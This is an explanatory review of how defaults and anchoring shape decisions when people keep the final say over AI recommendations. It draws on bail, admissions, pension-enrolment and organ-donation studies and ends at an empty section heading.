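# Defaults and anchoring when people keep the final decision over an AI recommendation

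## What it means to keep the final decision, and how influence on it is measured

Many organisations use AI systems that recommend a decision and leave a person to accept, change or reject it. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office opens an application for emergency housing support. The screen shows the recommendation "refuse" and two buttons, accept and reject, and nothing happens to the application until she clicks one. She may agree with the recommendation. She may also have the rent receipt that the software lists as missing, which came in the post that morning.

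A person has the final say over an AI recommendation when they have the formal right to accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Doctors reading scans work this way, and so do judges, lenders and university admissions officers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside human experts. One reason is that a human expert can be held legally accountable for a decision and an algorithm cannot.

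People disagree about how much the right to make the final decision is worth. Some think officials mostly approve whatever the software recommends, while others think trained professionals catch its mistakes and overrule it when they should. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, call the existing evidence mixed. Part of the reason is that some studies count how often people agree with a system, while others count how often people change their minds because of it, and the two counts can be very different.

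### Four arrangements, and where a default fits

Software can settle more or less of a decision before a person sees the case. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) orders the possibilities from least to most reliant on algorithms. A bail hearing can illustrate the differences. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes one from August 2018, when police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

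A case like his could be decided under any of Albright's four arrangements. With no algorithm, the judge decides from the charges and the record. With a prediction only, the judge also sees an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new offence. With a prediction plus a recommendation, the judge also sees a suggested action, for example "moderate risk: set no money bail". Under a rule that decides alone, every defendant below a certain risk level goes home without paying, whatever the judge thinks. The judge has the final say in all but the last arrangement.

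A prediction gives a probability, score or estimate without naming an action, while a recommendation names an action to take. Albright argues that turning a prediction into a recommendation takes a value judgment, a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and that the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. Suppose a model puts a borrower's risk of not repaying at 8%. A bank with a 10% cut-off will recommend the loan, and a bank with a 5% cut-off will recommend refusal. Researchers often lump predictions and recommendations together as "the algorithm", which is a mistake if recommendations have an effect of their own, as Albright finds they did for bail in Kentucky.

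A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Albright's four arrangements don't specify what happens in that case. Defaults can exist without an algorithm, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object. The caseworker's screen has no default and requires an active choice, meaning that she must pick an option to proceed. If the software were changed so that "refuse" took effect at five o'clock unless she objected, the recommendation would become a default, which falls between an ordinary recommendation and a rule that decides alone. She would keep the final say, but if she were too busy to open the file, the software would work like a rule.

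McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a decision-maker may treat a recommendation as a default action, even where the interface has no timer or pre-ticked box, because departing from it has a downside for them. Their examples are a judge reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment and a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating from recommended procedures.

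### Words for what the person does

The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that people follow, and the override rate is the share they don't. An office can calculate both from its logs.

For advice that comes as a number, accepting and rejecting are too coarse, since people often move part of the way. Psychologists therefore use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

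weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, sees the advice "500 km", and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and a person who adopts it outright scores 1. In about 6% of cases in the literature, the final estimate goes past the advice, and researchers commonly cap the score at 1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, which is appropriate because such a case carries no information about influence.

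An average of this measure can hide very different responses to advice. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies of advice typically report a mean of about 0.3. That mean could come from people who favour their own judgment but move a little toward the advice, or from a group in which seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely.

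An anchor is a value that people see before judging and that pulls their judgment towards it. The weight of advice cannot capture this directly, because a person who sees the number first has no first estimate to move away from. Accuracy figures may not reveal it either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI support. Participants who saw no recommendations held to a cautious standard of evidence. Recommendations acted as a "moving anchor" on that standard, even though performance stayed the same.

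Automation bias means following a wrong automated recommendation against available evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The caseworker shows it if she accepts "refuse" with the receipt in front of her, or if she overlooks a forged signature because the screen had no warning about signatures. Ratification means accepting a recommendation without making a judgment of one's own that could have changed the outcome. A person can ratify even a good recommendation, because the term describes how they came to accept it.

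Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. A person can have one without the other. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how an operator can stay responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the judgment.

### Why a high acceptance rate does not prove ratification

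Two reviewers who use the same software might each accept 96 of 100 recommendations, so their logs would show the same acceptance rate. If we could know what each would have decided alone, we might find that reviewer A would have agreed with 80 of the recommendations and reviewer B with 96.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Would have agreed with, judging alone | 80 | 96 |
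| Fewest decisions the system can have changed | 16 | 0 |
| Most decisions the system can have changed | 24 | 8 |

The system changed at least 16 of reviewer A's decisions, since A's agreement with it rose from 80 to 96. It may have changed none of reviewer B's. The upper limits are higher because a recommendation can also push people away. If A would have agreed with the system on all four rejected cases without seeing the recommendation, then A switched towards the system 20 times and away from it four times. Similarly, B could have switched four times in each direction, which would leave B's total agreement unchanged.

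Reviewer B's 96% could therefore come from careful work on every file by someone who happens to see cases much as the software does, or from clicking accept on 96 files without reading them. In the second case B ratified the recommendations, even if B would have reached the same answers anyway and the system changed nothing. Reviewer A might be the more conscientious of the two. The software may have pointed out 16 arithmetical slips, and A may have checked and corrected each one. Changing one's mind on good advice is not ratification. So the number of decisions a system changed doesn't measure how attentive the person was, and measuring attention requires looking at what people do when the recommendation is wrong.

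Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make a related complaint that in experiments with AI advice, an agreement figure doesn't show whether people relied on the system or their judgments overlapped with the AI's. Many researchers therefore now report two figures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the number of decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. The switch fraction is the number of decisions a person switched to match the system, divided by the number where the person disagreed at first. Reviewers A and B both have an agreement fraction of 0.96. A's switch fraction is at least 16/20, or 0.8, but B's could be anything from 0 to 1, because B disagreed only four times and the totals don't show how many of those decisions B switched.

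*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested how people respond to advice from several AIs at once. On one task, participants agreed with a unanimous panel in 91% of decisions, but when they had started out disagreeing with it, they switched to its answer only 56% of the time.

### Two designs that measure influence

A recommendation's influence is the difference between what a person decides after seeing it and what the same person would have decided without it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) formally models a person's response by whether they comply with the algorithm and what they would decide without a recommendation. An acceptance rate alone gives neither, so to measure influence, researchers have to compare decisions with unaided judgments or randomise the recommendation.

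The unaided-judgment design collects decisions that people make without the recommendation. Laboratory studies usually use the judge-advisor procedure, in which a participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction and the weight of advice case by case. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 used this procedure or something close to it.

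People tend to keep their own answers in such comparisons. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on matters from skin lesions to news headlines. In five of the datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Human and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in those cases, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve whatever they see. But having to commit to an answer first may itself make participants hold on to it, whereas the caseworker sees "refuse" on the screen from the start. Raees and Papangelis also report that 20 of their 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, who had no professional stake in the answer.

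Judges can hardly rule twice on every defendant, so a field study can take its unaided judgments from other cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail to go free. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw the output of a scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, with a recommendation for or against cash bail. In the remaining cases, the researchers knew the recommendation but the judge did not.

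The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore accounts for about 5.6 percentage points of agreement (standard error 2.0), and the 75.5% figure alone would overstate the tool's influence. As with the two reviewers, the 5.6-point difference is a net figure, so switches in opposite directions would cancel out. The overall rate of cash bail was 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it, so a comparison of bail rates would have missed this effect.

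In the randomised-recommendation design, everyone sees a recommendation from the system, and chance determines which one. Researchers measure pass-through, the share of a randomised difference between two recommendations that carries through to people's final decisions. Suppose that software suggests a grant of £1,000 for a random half of similar applicants and £800 for the other half, and that officials award an average of £900 to the first group and £850 to the second. The recommendations differed by £200 and the awards by £50, so pass-through is 0.25. It would be 1 if the software fully controlled the awards and 0 if officials ignored its suggestions.

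Lee and colleagues measured how AI scores influenced admissions officers at a selective US university without deliberately giving the officers worse advice about some applicants, which would be unethical. They trained two models of similar accuracy to predict admission, each giving applicants a score from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and a random draw determined which score the officers saw. The score was a prediction, with no recommended action attached. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often at every step up the scale, but showing an applicant's higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is not distinguishable from zero. Applicants with higher scores got in more often largely because the scores and the officers' decisions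 reflected the same qualities in the applicants.

The margin of error allows for an effect of one percentage point, which would not be trivial for the applicants on whom the models disagreed, because only about 4% of them got in. Also, because every officer saw some score, the experiment measures only the effect of seeing one score rather than another. It would not detect whether having scores at all changed which files officers read first or how long they spent on them.

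Habit also complicates both designs. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most such studies treat a judge's tendency to follow an algorithm as fixed, when the set-up of the experiment can itself change it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examine the consequences for trials that show or hide the recommendation case by case. In one of their simplified models, the chance that a person agrees with the system is a baseline, plus an immediate boost when the recommendation is visible, plus a further boost that grows with past exposure. Suppose the baseline is 80%, the immediate boost is 5 points, and habit adds 10 points for someone who always has the tool. In an office that uses the tool on every case, agreement climbs to 95%. In a trial that shows the recommendation on a random half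 of cases, habit adds only about 5 points, so agreement on the assisted cases settles near 90%. The trial reports a 10-point effect, but the tool will have a 15-point effect once the office adopts it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. This separates the tool's immediate effect from the effect of habit and shows how people decide once the tool is gone. It requires more decision-makers than simpler designs, and few trials have attempted anything similar. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

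## Defaults in pension saving and organ donation

Most of what researchers know about defaults outside the laboratory comes from pension plans and organ donor registers. In both cases, people keep the final decision. An employee can leave a pension plan that her employer enrolled her in, and a citizen can refuse to donate organs in a country that presumes consent. Employers and governments have changed these defaults on known dates, so researchers can compare people before and after a change.

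The two usual arrangements have short names. Under opt-in, a person is out unless she acts. Under opt-out, she is in unless she acts.

### Why people stay with a default

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, give the three usual reasons why people stick with defaults: a default is easy to accept, it implies a recommendation, and it sets the reference point from which people judge the alternatives.

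The effort of switching includes finding and filling in the form, as well as the unpleasantness of thinking about the question, which for organ donation means thinking about one's own death. Implied endorsement is the recommendation people read into a default. A new employee who finds 3% of her salary going into a pension may assume that her employer considers 3% sensible. The feeling of already having the option matters because people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Someone already in the plan sees leaving as a loss, while someone outside it sees joining as only a possible gain.

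A simple inequality shows how far effort alone can go. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, take it from earlier work by Abadie and Gay. Let v be how much better off a person feels as a donor than as a non-donor, so that v is negative for someone who would rather not donate. Let c be the cost of declaring a preference. Then:

- under opt-in, a person registers only if v > c
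- under opt-out, a person objects only if v < −c

People with strong views act under either rule and get what they want. People whose v lies between −c and c do nothing, so they get the default.

The same inequality applies to pensions. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, who value being in its pension plan at amounts spread evenly from −$400 to +$600. Changing their status takes each of them time and trouble equivalent to $250.

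| Rule | Who acts | Employees in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The 350 who value the plan at more than $250 sign up | 350 |
| Opt-out | The 150 who value it at less than −$250 leave | 850 |
| Active choice | All 1,000 answer | 600 |

Opt-in leaves out 250 people who would mildly prefer to be in, while opt-out keeps in 250 who would mildly prefer to be out. Active choice puts everyone where they want to be, but all 1,000 have to answer.

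*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Choukhmane in which a $250 cost of changing the pension setting is enough to explain both why new workers don't sign up under opt-in and why they don't leave under opt-out. In the model, new workers often change jobs and gain full ownership of their employer's contributions only over two years, so having the wrong setting for a few months costs them little.

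Endorsement and the feeling of ownership change v, not c. If employees read the default as advice, opt-out might raise everyone's v by $100 and opt-in might lower it by $100. In the example, 950 employees would then be in the plan under opt-out and 250 under opt-in, so the gap would grow from 50 to 70 percentage points. Replacing the paper form with a single click would remove most of the effort, but employees could still treat the default as advice.

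Whether a default serves people also depends on why it influences their choices. Governments often defend defaults by arguing that people end up with what they themselves want. In *Nudging to donate organs*, Beraldo and Karpus (2021) argue that this defence fails for at least one of the commonly proposed explanations of why defaults work, and that for the others it is often unclear whether the conditions the defence needs are met.

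### Automatic enrolment in pension plans

The standard American workplace pension is the 401(k). Employees pay a share of their salary into it, and employers often add a matching amount. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review some 25 years of their research on these plans. That research began with a 2001 paper by Madrian and Shea about a large US corporation that switched from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Among staff with between three and 15 months of service, participation was 37% for those who joined before the switch and 86% for those who joined after it.

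When Madrian and Shea observed the automatically enrolled workers, nearly two-thirds were still in the plan, with the contribution rate and investments that the employer had picked.

Later work at other large employers confirmed the effect and showed that it shrinks over time. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months of service, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. The gap narrows mainly because people under opt-in keep signing up, many of whom had apparently meant to join all along. In a 2001 survey at one large employer, 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

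The default contribution rate had little effect on whether people joined but a large effect on how much they saved. One employer raised its default from 3% of salary to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full matching contribution. Under the 3% default, 28% of employees with 15 to 24 months of service contributed 3%, and 24% had moved to 6%. Under the 6% default, 4% contributed 3% and 49% contributed 6%.

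Money moved people less than the default did. When an employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching contributions, participation fell by 8 percentage points.

Two other designs help to separate the effect of being enrolled from the effect of being asked. One large employer at first required new staff to state a contribution rate by a deadline, a design known as active choice, and later changed to ordinary opt-in. Three months into the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and the opt-in group took two and a half years to reach the same level. Neither design enrolled people by default, so the difference came from requiring an answer. This fits the idea that many employees want to save but put off the paperwork.

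The other design, Quick Enrollment, gave employees who were not yet in the plan a form with one box to tick. Ticking it enrolled them at a contribution rate and in investments the employer had already selected. Doing nothing kept them out, so the employer recommended an option without making it the default. At two large employers, Quick Enrollment raised participation among these employees by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months, and later work found it equally effective at preselected rates of 2%, 3% and 4%. This effect was much smaller than that of automatic enrolment, though the comparison is rough because people who had already passed up the plan are harder to recruit than new staff.

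### Smaller effects in the long run

High participation in the first year does not guarantee much larger pensions. Choi and colleagues studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises an employee's contribution by 1% of salary each year, up to a ceiling, unless the employee objects. The researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before it.

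For each worker, they calculated the constant share of salary that would have produced the same retirement savings by the end of the job, assuming a 5% annual return and subtracting withdrawals. They then assumed that people would behave the same way in every later job, under the same kind of plan. This gave an estimate of how a permanent policy would affect saving over many jobs, which cannot be learned from comparing participation rates.

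Automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6 percentage points of income on this measure. For someone earning $40,000, that is $240 a year. Beshears and colleagues break down the calculation for the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone:

| What the calculation includes | Estimated rise in saving, percentage points of income |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in the first year, projected forward | 2.2 |
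| Behaviour over the first five years | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Withdrawals on leaving the job | 0.6 |

The first reduction occurs because workers under opt-in raise their contributions over time, while many automatically enrolled workers leave theirs unchanged. At one firm where the default was 5% of salary and staff already saved a lot, the gap in total contributions between the two groups fell from 2.3% of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% within a year. More people took part under automatic enrolment, so the similar averages suggest that the default kept some employees below the rate they would have chosen themselves.

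Job changes account for much of the rest. Between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years, depending on the firm. Many left before they fully owned the employer's contributions, and departing workers withdrew 42% of the balances in cash. A second default caused some of these withdrawals. During the study period, the law allowed employers to close a departing worker's account if it held less than $1,000 and post a cheque, unless the worker gave other instructions. Almost all the money in such small accounts left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the cash-out default undid part of the effect of the enrolment default.

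Automatic escalation had an even smaller effect. When two firms added it to existing automatic enrolment, saving rose by 0.2 percentage points of income, according to the December 2024 version of the paper by Choi and colleagues (the August version gave 0.3). Earlier research had led people to expect about 85% of employees to accept escalation. At the five firms with this feature, 40% of the employees still working there escalated on the first date. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% escalated on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Not all the others objected, since some already paid in more than the ceiling, but even among those below it, acceptance was far short of 85%.

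Acceptance was higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, where around 63% of employees accepted escalation after one year. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have been more aware of each escalation date. This is a conjecture, but it fits the cost-of-switching inequality, because people who don't notice a change can't weigh it. When Choi and colleagues redid their calculation with Vanguard's acceptance rates, the effect of escalation alone rose from 0.2 to 0.9 points, still well below the early projections.

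Nine firms are a small sample, and the effects varied a lot between them. People who withdraw money between jobs may also need it more then than in retirement. But the findings are consistent with each other. The default strongly affected whether people were in the plan in their first months, but it had much less effect on how much they had saved years later, because that depended on many further decisions.

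### Organ donation in experiments and on registers

The best-known experiment on organ donation defaults dates from 2003. Participants imagined that they had moved to a new state and had to settle their donor status. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% agreed to donate, and when the default was to be a donor, 82% did. When there was no default and participants had to answer yes or no, 79% agreed. This was close to the opt-out result, which suggested that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default had held them back.

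Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated this experiment as part of a study with 1,920 US participants. The web page preselected "yes" or "no" according to the default, and participants could change it with one click. Consent was 62.5% under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% with no default. The three conditions ranked in the same order as in 2003, but the gap between opt-in and opt-out was 11 percentage points instead of 40. Opt-out multiplied the odds of consenting by 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.19), compared with 5.93 (2.48 to 14.20) in the original. The original estimate was less precise because the experiment was small.

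Changing the answer took one click, so effort can hardly explain even the 11-point gap. It is more likely that people took the default as an endorsement and felt they were already donors.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a 2002 experiment on whether people want notifications about health surveys, and the default effect disappeared, with about 61% agreeing under both opt-in and opt-out. The wording of the question had a large effect instead. With "Notify me about more health surveys", 91.7% ended up agreeing to notifications, compared with 28.9% with "Do NOT notify me". When the offer was information about organ donation, the negative wording produced more agreement. One possible explanation is that many participants answered "yes" to the surveys and "no" to the organ donation material without taking in the word "not". If so, their choices were poor evidence of what they wanted.

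The 2003 paper also compared consent rates in 11 European countries. Consent averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries, according to the summary in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). Governments took notice, and England, Scotland and the Netherlands have since switched to opt-out.

However, the two percentages measure different things. In an opt-in country, the consent rate is the share of people who signed up. In an opt-out country, it is the share who did not object, including those who never thought about the question or don't know that the register exists. *Differential impact of opt-in, opt-out policies on deceased organ donation rates* (Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado, 2022) reports that fewer than 0.5% of the French population were on the refusal register in 2017,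 but this does not show that the rest had decided to donate.

### Whether opt-out produces more donors

Comparisons between countries tend to find higher rates of organ donation from deceased donors under opt-out. Felder and Abbasi compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. Opt-out countries carried out 56.3 transplants from deceased donors per million people a year, compared with 49.4 in opt-in countries. Transplants from living donors, who mostly give a kidney, were less common in opt-out countries, at 6.1 per million compared with 12.9, so the totals were almost identical, at about 62.4 in both groups. After adjusting for health spending and for whether a country is mostly Catholic, Felder and Abbasi estimated that opt-out countries carried out about 9.6 more transplants from deceased donors per million.

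This difference is hard to attribute to the default because countries that chose opt-out may differ in other ways that affect donation. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries are mostly Catholic, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries, and all five countries with a common-law tradition use opt-in. Comparing the same country before and after a switch avoids many of these problems.

Dallacker and colleagues analysed the five countries with a usable record of switching defaults, which are Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Their data start between 1988 and 2000, depending on the country, and run to 2022. The odds that a person became a deceased donor rose by about 2.7% a year whichever default was in force. The switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds (interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise). They found no sign that donations grew faster in the years after a switch, and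 their statistical comparison strongly favoured a model that leaves out the policy change.

The evidence from five countries is limited. The analysis excludes another 34 opt-out countries, mostly because they switched before good records began. The method also compares each country with its own earlier trend, so another change around the time of the switch could hide an effect.

Güntürkün and colleagues added a comparison group. They followed 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, six that switched to opt-out (Argentina, England, the Netherlands, Scotland, Slovakia and Wales) and 18 that kept opt-in. Compared with the countries that kept opt-in, those that switched gained an estimated 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year, or about 7%. The 95% interval runs from −0.70 to 3.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of around 18%. The estimates differ between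 countries, with increases of about five per million in Argentina and Wales and a fall of about three per million in England.

The rate of living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.026). The rate fell in all six countries, though not every decline was statistically significant. Living and deceased donors combined fell by 3.38 per million, which could be due to chance. The combined total is also misleading, because a deceased donor can give several organs, while a kidney from a living donor usually works better for the patient.

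Güntürkün and colleagues attribute the fall in living donors to beliefs about supply. If everyone is a donor by default, people may conclude that there are enough organs. In a survey of 435 people in Germany, which has opt-in, and Austria, which has opt-out, Austrians were less willing than Germans to give an organ while alive to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to a close family member. Three further experiments tested the explanation by varying the default, the registration rate or what participants read about the shortage.

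The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. England, the Netherlands and Scotland all switched in 2020 or 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have disrupted living donation more in some countries than in others. The comparison removes only effects that were equal across countries. In the three countries that switched earlier, the estimated falls in living donors were of similar size, but the intervals were wide and included zero.

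Taken together, the studies that follow countries over time are better evidence about switching defaults than comparisons between countries. They suggest that changing the default alone does little to increase deceased donation on average, though they can't rule out a moderate increase. Spain adopted opt-out in 1979, but its donation rates began to rise only about ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues report that researchers attribute the rise to a network of transplant coordinators and to education programmes.

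### The family's last word

A default that raises recorded consent from 15% to 98% might not change the number of donations, because the register is usually not the last step. In most countries, doctors ask the family, who can decide if the dead person left no instructions. In many countries, the family can also overrule recorded consent.

Molina-Pérez and colleagues compared opt-in and opt-out organ donation across nine combinations of the dead person's wishes and the family's. The person who died may have agreed, refused or left no known preference, and the family may be in favour, against or without a known view. Opt-in and opt-out lead to the same result in eight of these combinations. They differ only when neither the dead person's wishes nor the family's are known, for example because there are no relatives or doctors can't reach them in time.

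Dutch data show how much families limit the effect of the default. In 2018, when the Netherlands still had opt-in, 63% of its 1,039 potential donors had left no known decision. The default would have settled these cases if only the dead person's wishes counted. But families refused in 43% of all cases and agreed in 16%, so the default could apply only in the remaining 4%, where nobody had expressed a view.

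Across the countries with data, this share was typically between 0% and 5%, but was higher in Brazil, South Africa and Sweden. Even then, doctors do not always use the default. In France, Sweden and Turkey, hospitals listed being unable to contact relatives as a reason for not taking organs, although the law allowed them to go ahead.

Felder and Abbasi's theoretical prediction that opt-out produces more donors depends on the assumption that families generally don't go against the legal default. Given Molina-Pérez and colleagues' data, that assumption is hard to accept for the countries they cover. The default might still have indirect effects, such as prompting families to talk about donation. The calculation with nine combinations leaves out such effects by design.

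The default also changes what relatives can infer about a person's wishes. Under opt-in, a registered donor took a step to become one, so relatives can treat the registration as a real wish. Under opt-out, a person may count as a donor because they agreed, never thought about it or didn't know about the rule. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one, and they argue that unsure relatives are more likely to refuse. This could explain why, in Molina-Pérez and colleagues' calculations, asking the family increases donations under opt-in and reduces them under opt-out.

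*Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation* (Kessler and Roth, 2025) reports that in New England from 2010 to 2012, hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had actively registered as a donor. Registration may not account for the whole difference, because people who register may also have families who favour donation.

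### Requiring a yes or a no

If people are willing to donate their organs but avoid the question, requiring an answer should increase registrations. Under US law, donors must make an affirmative statement, which rules out opt-out, so many states adopted this approach instead. California replaced the optional tick box on its driving licence form with a yes-or-no question in 2011, and New York made a similar change in 2013. Of the 50 US jurisdictions whose forms Kessler and Roth could obtain, 41 used a yes-or-no question.

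Kessler and Roth tested this with real registrations. Their software was connected to the Massachusetts donor registry and let 1,043 residents change their donor status. A random half saw a box to tick, and the others had to select yes or no. Among the 377 people who were not yet donors, those who had to answer registered about 4 percentage points less often, with a standard error of 4.6. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more in this group, so it can't rule out a small benefit from requiring an answer. It does rule out anything like the 37-point benefit in the 2003 experiment.

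Kessler and Roth also compared registration rates in California, New York and Hawaii, where the wording had changed, with rates in other states. They found no overall effect either. These comparisons could detect changes of about 2.5 points, so they are a more sensitive test than the experiment.

The number who registered after seeing either form may be the more useful finding. Everyone in the study had a Massachusetts licence or identity card, so they had all had at least one earlier chance to register. When Kessler and Roth asked again, 27% of the unregistered participants joined, and fewer than 1% of registered donors withdrew. Some may have joined to please the researchers, although the share who joined was almost the same online and in person.

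This helps to explain why requiring an answer worked for pensions but not for organ donation. Under the opt-in pension, an employee had to start the process herself and had no deadline. With active choice, the employer asked her to decide and required an answer. In the Massachusetts experiment, both groups were asked, and the only difference was whether they could skip the question. On this reading, the people opt-in misses are mostly those who never get round to the question, and requiring an answer adds little once people have been asked.

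### The average effect and the problem of publication bias

A meta-analysis of 58 default studies with 73,675 participants found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Most of the studies found that people chose an option more often when it was the default, but several found no significant effect and two found a negative one. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and larger effects when people saw the default as a recommendation or felt they already had the option.

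The average of 0.68 combines effects of very different sizes. A standard formula converts an odds ratio to an approximate d by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π (about 0.55). On this scale, Madrian and Shea's rise from 37% to 86% gives about 1.3. The organ donation experiment gives about 1.0 in its 2003 version and about 0.3 in the 2023 replication. A designer who expected 0.68 in every setting would greatly underestimate some effects and greatly overestimate others.

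The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. This problem led to a public dispute over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of d = 0.43, while acknowledging some publication bias. Later that year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for the bias and estimated an average of d = 0.04, with an interval that reached down to zero. They added that the effects varied a great deal, so some nudges might work even if the average is close to zero.

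There is similar evidence for other kinds of nudges. Choi and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Linos, who found that nudges run by government units had smaller effects than those in academic journals and attributed 60% to 70% of the difference to publication bias. But they left out nudges that change a default, so their result provides little direct evidence about defaults.

Automatic enrolment is much less vulnerable to this criticism than the average is. It raises participation by tens of percentage points. This effect appears in the payroll and pension records of many employers, and it recurs in the work of Choi and colleagues, whose main finding was that the long-run effect is disappointing. However, Choi and colleagues identified some of their firms by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees at one contribution rate, which they say could favour the more successful policies.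 The experiments on hypothetical organ donation are weaker evidence. The best-known one had few participants, and its effect shrank when others repeated it with many more.

### What carries over to AI recommendations

The difference between 37% and 86% participation came mostly from employees who did nothing. When a person reviews AI recommendations, someone has asked her to look at the case. The caseworker with the housing application faces an active choice, so her situation is closer to the Massachusetts forms, where both groups had the question in front of them, than to automatic enrolment. An agency therefore can't use pension figures to predict how often its staff will accept the software's recommendations.

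Effort still matters to a reviewer, but not in the same way as to an employee. An employee weighs the benefit of switching against the effort of acting at all. The reviewer has to act either way, so only the extra work of rejecting rather than accepting matters. If both take one click, that extra work could be close to zero. It grows if rejecting requires a written explanation, or if she can accept without reading the file but must read it to reject. Her threshold for rejecting then rises in the same way as c in the inequality, and she accepts the software's recommendation when she has only a mild doubt.

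Implied endorsement carries over most directly, because an AI recommendation makes explicit what a default only implies. The nearest pension equivalent is Quick Enrollment, in which employees had to tick a box to accept a ready-made choice. It enrolled 10 to 20% of those who had stayed out. The feeling of already having the option probably carries over less well, because a caseworker does not own the refusal recommended on her screen. She may still be reluctant to depart from it because she sees doing so as a risk to herself, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges and doctors.

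Pension choices and casework decisions also differ in what counts as a mistake. An employee with no strong view about her pension loses little by staying with the default, and she can change it the next month. A caseworker decides about somebody else's housing, and she may lack a strong view only because she has not opened the file. Many pension savers corrected their contributions over the following years, but an applicant can't count on the caseworker to come back to a closed case.

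Under presumed consent, relatives can't tell from an opt-out register whether the person who died had considered donation. Similarly, a log of accepted AI recommendations doesn't show who considered the question, although it is better evidence than the register because each entry records an action.

The evidence from automatic enrolment applies much more directly if an agency turns its recommendations into defaults, because a recommendation then takes effect even if staff never open the file, just as employees are enrolled even if they never open the pension form.

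## How a recommended value pulls a person's own estimate

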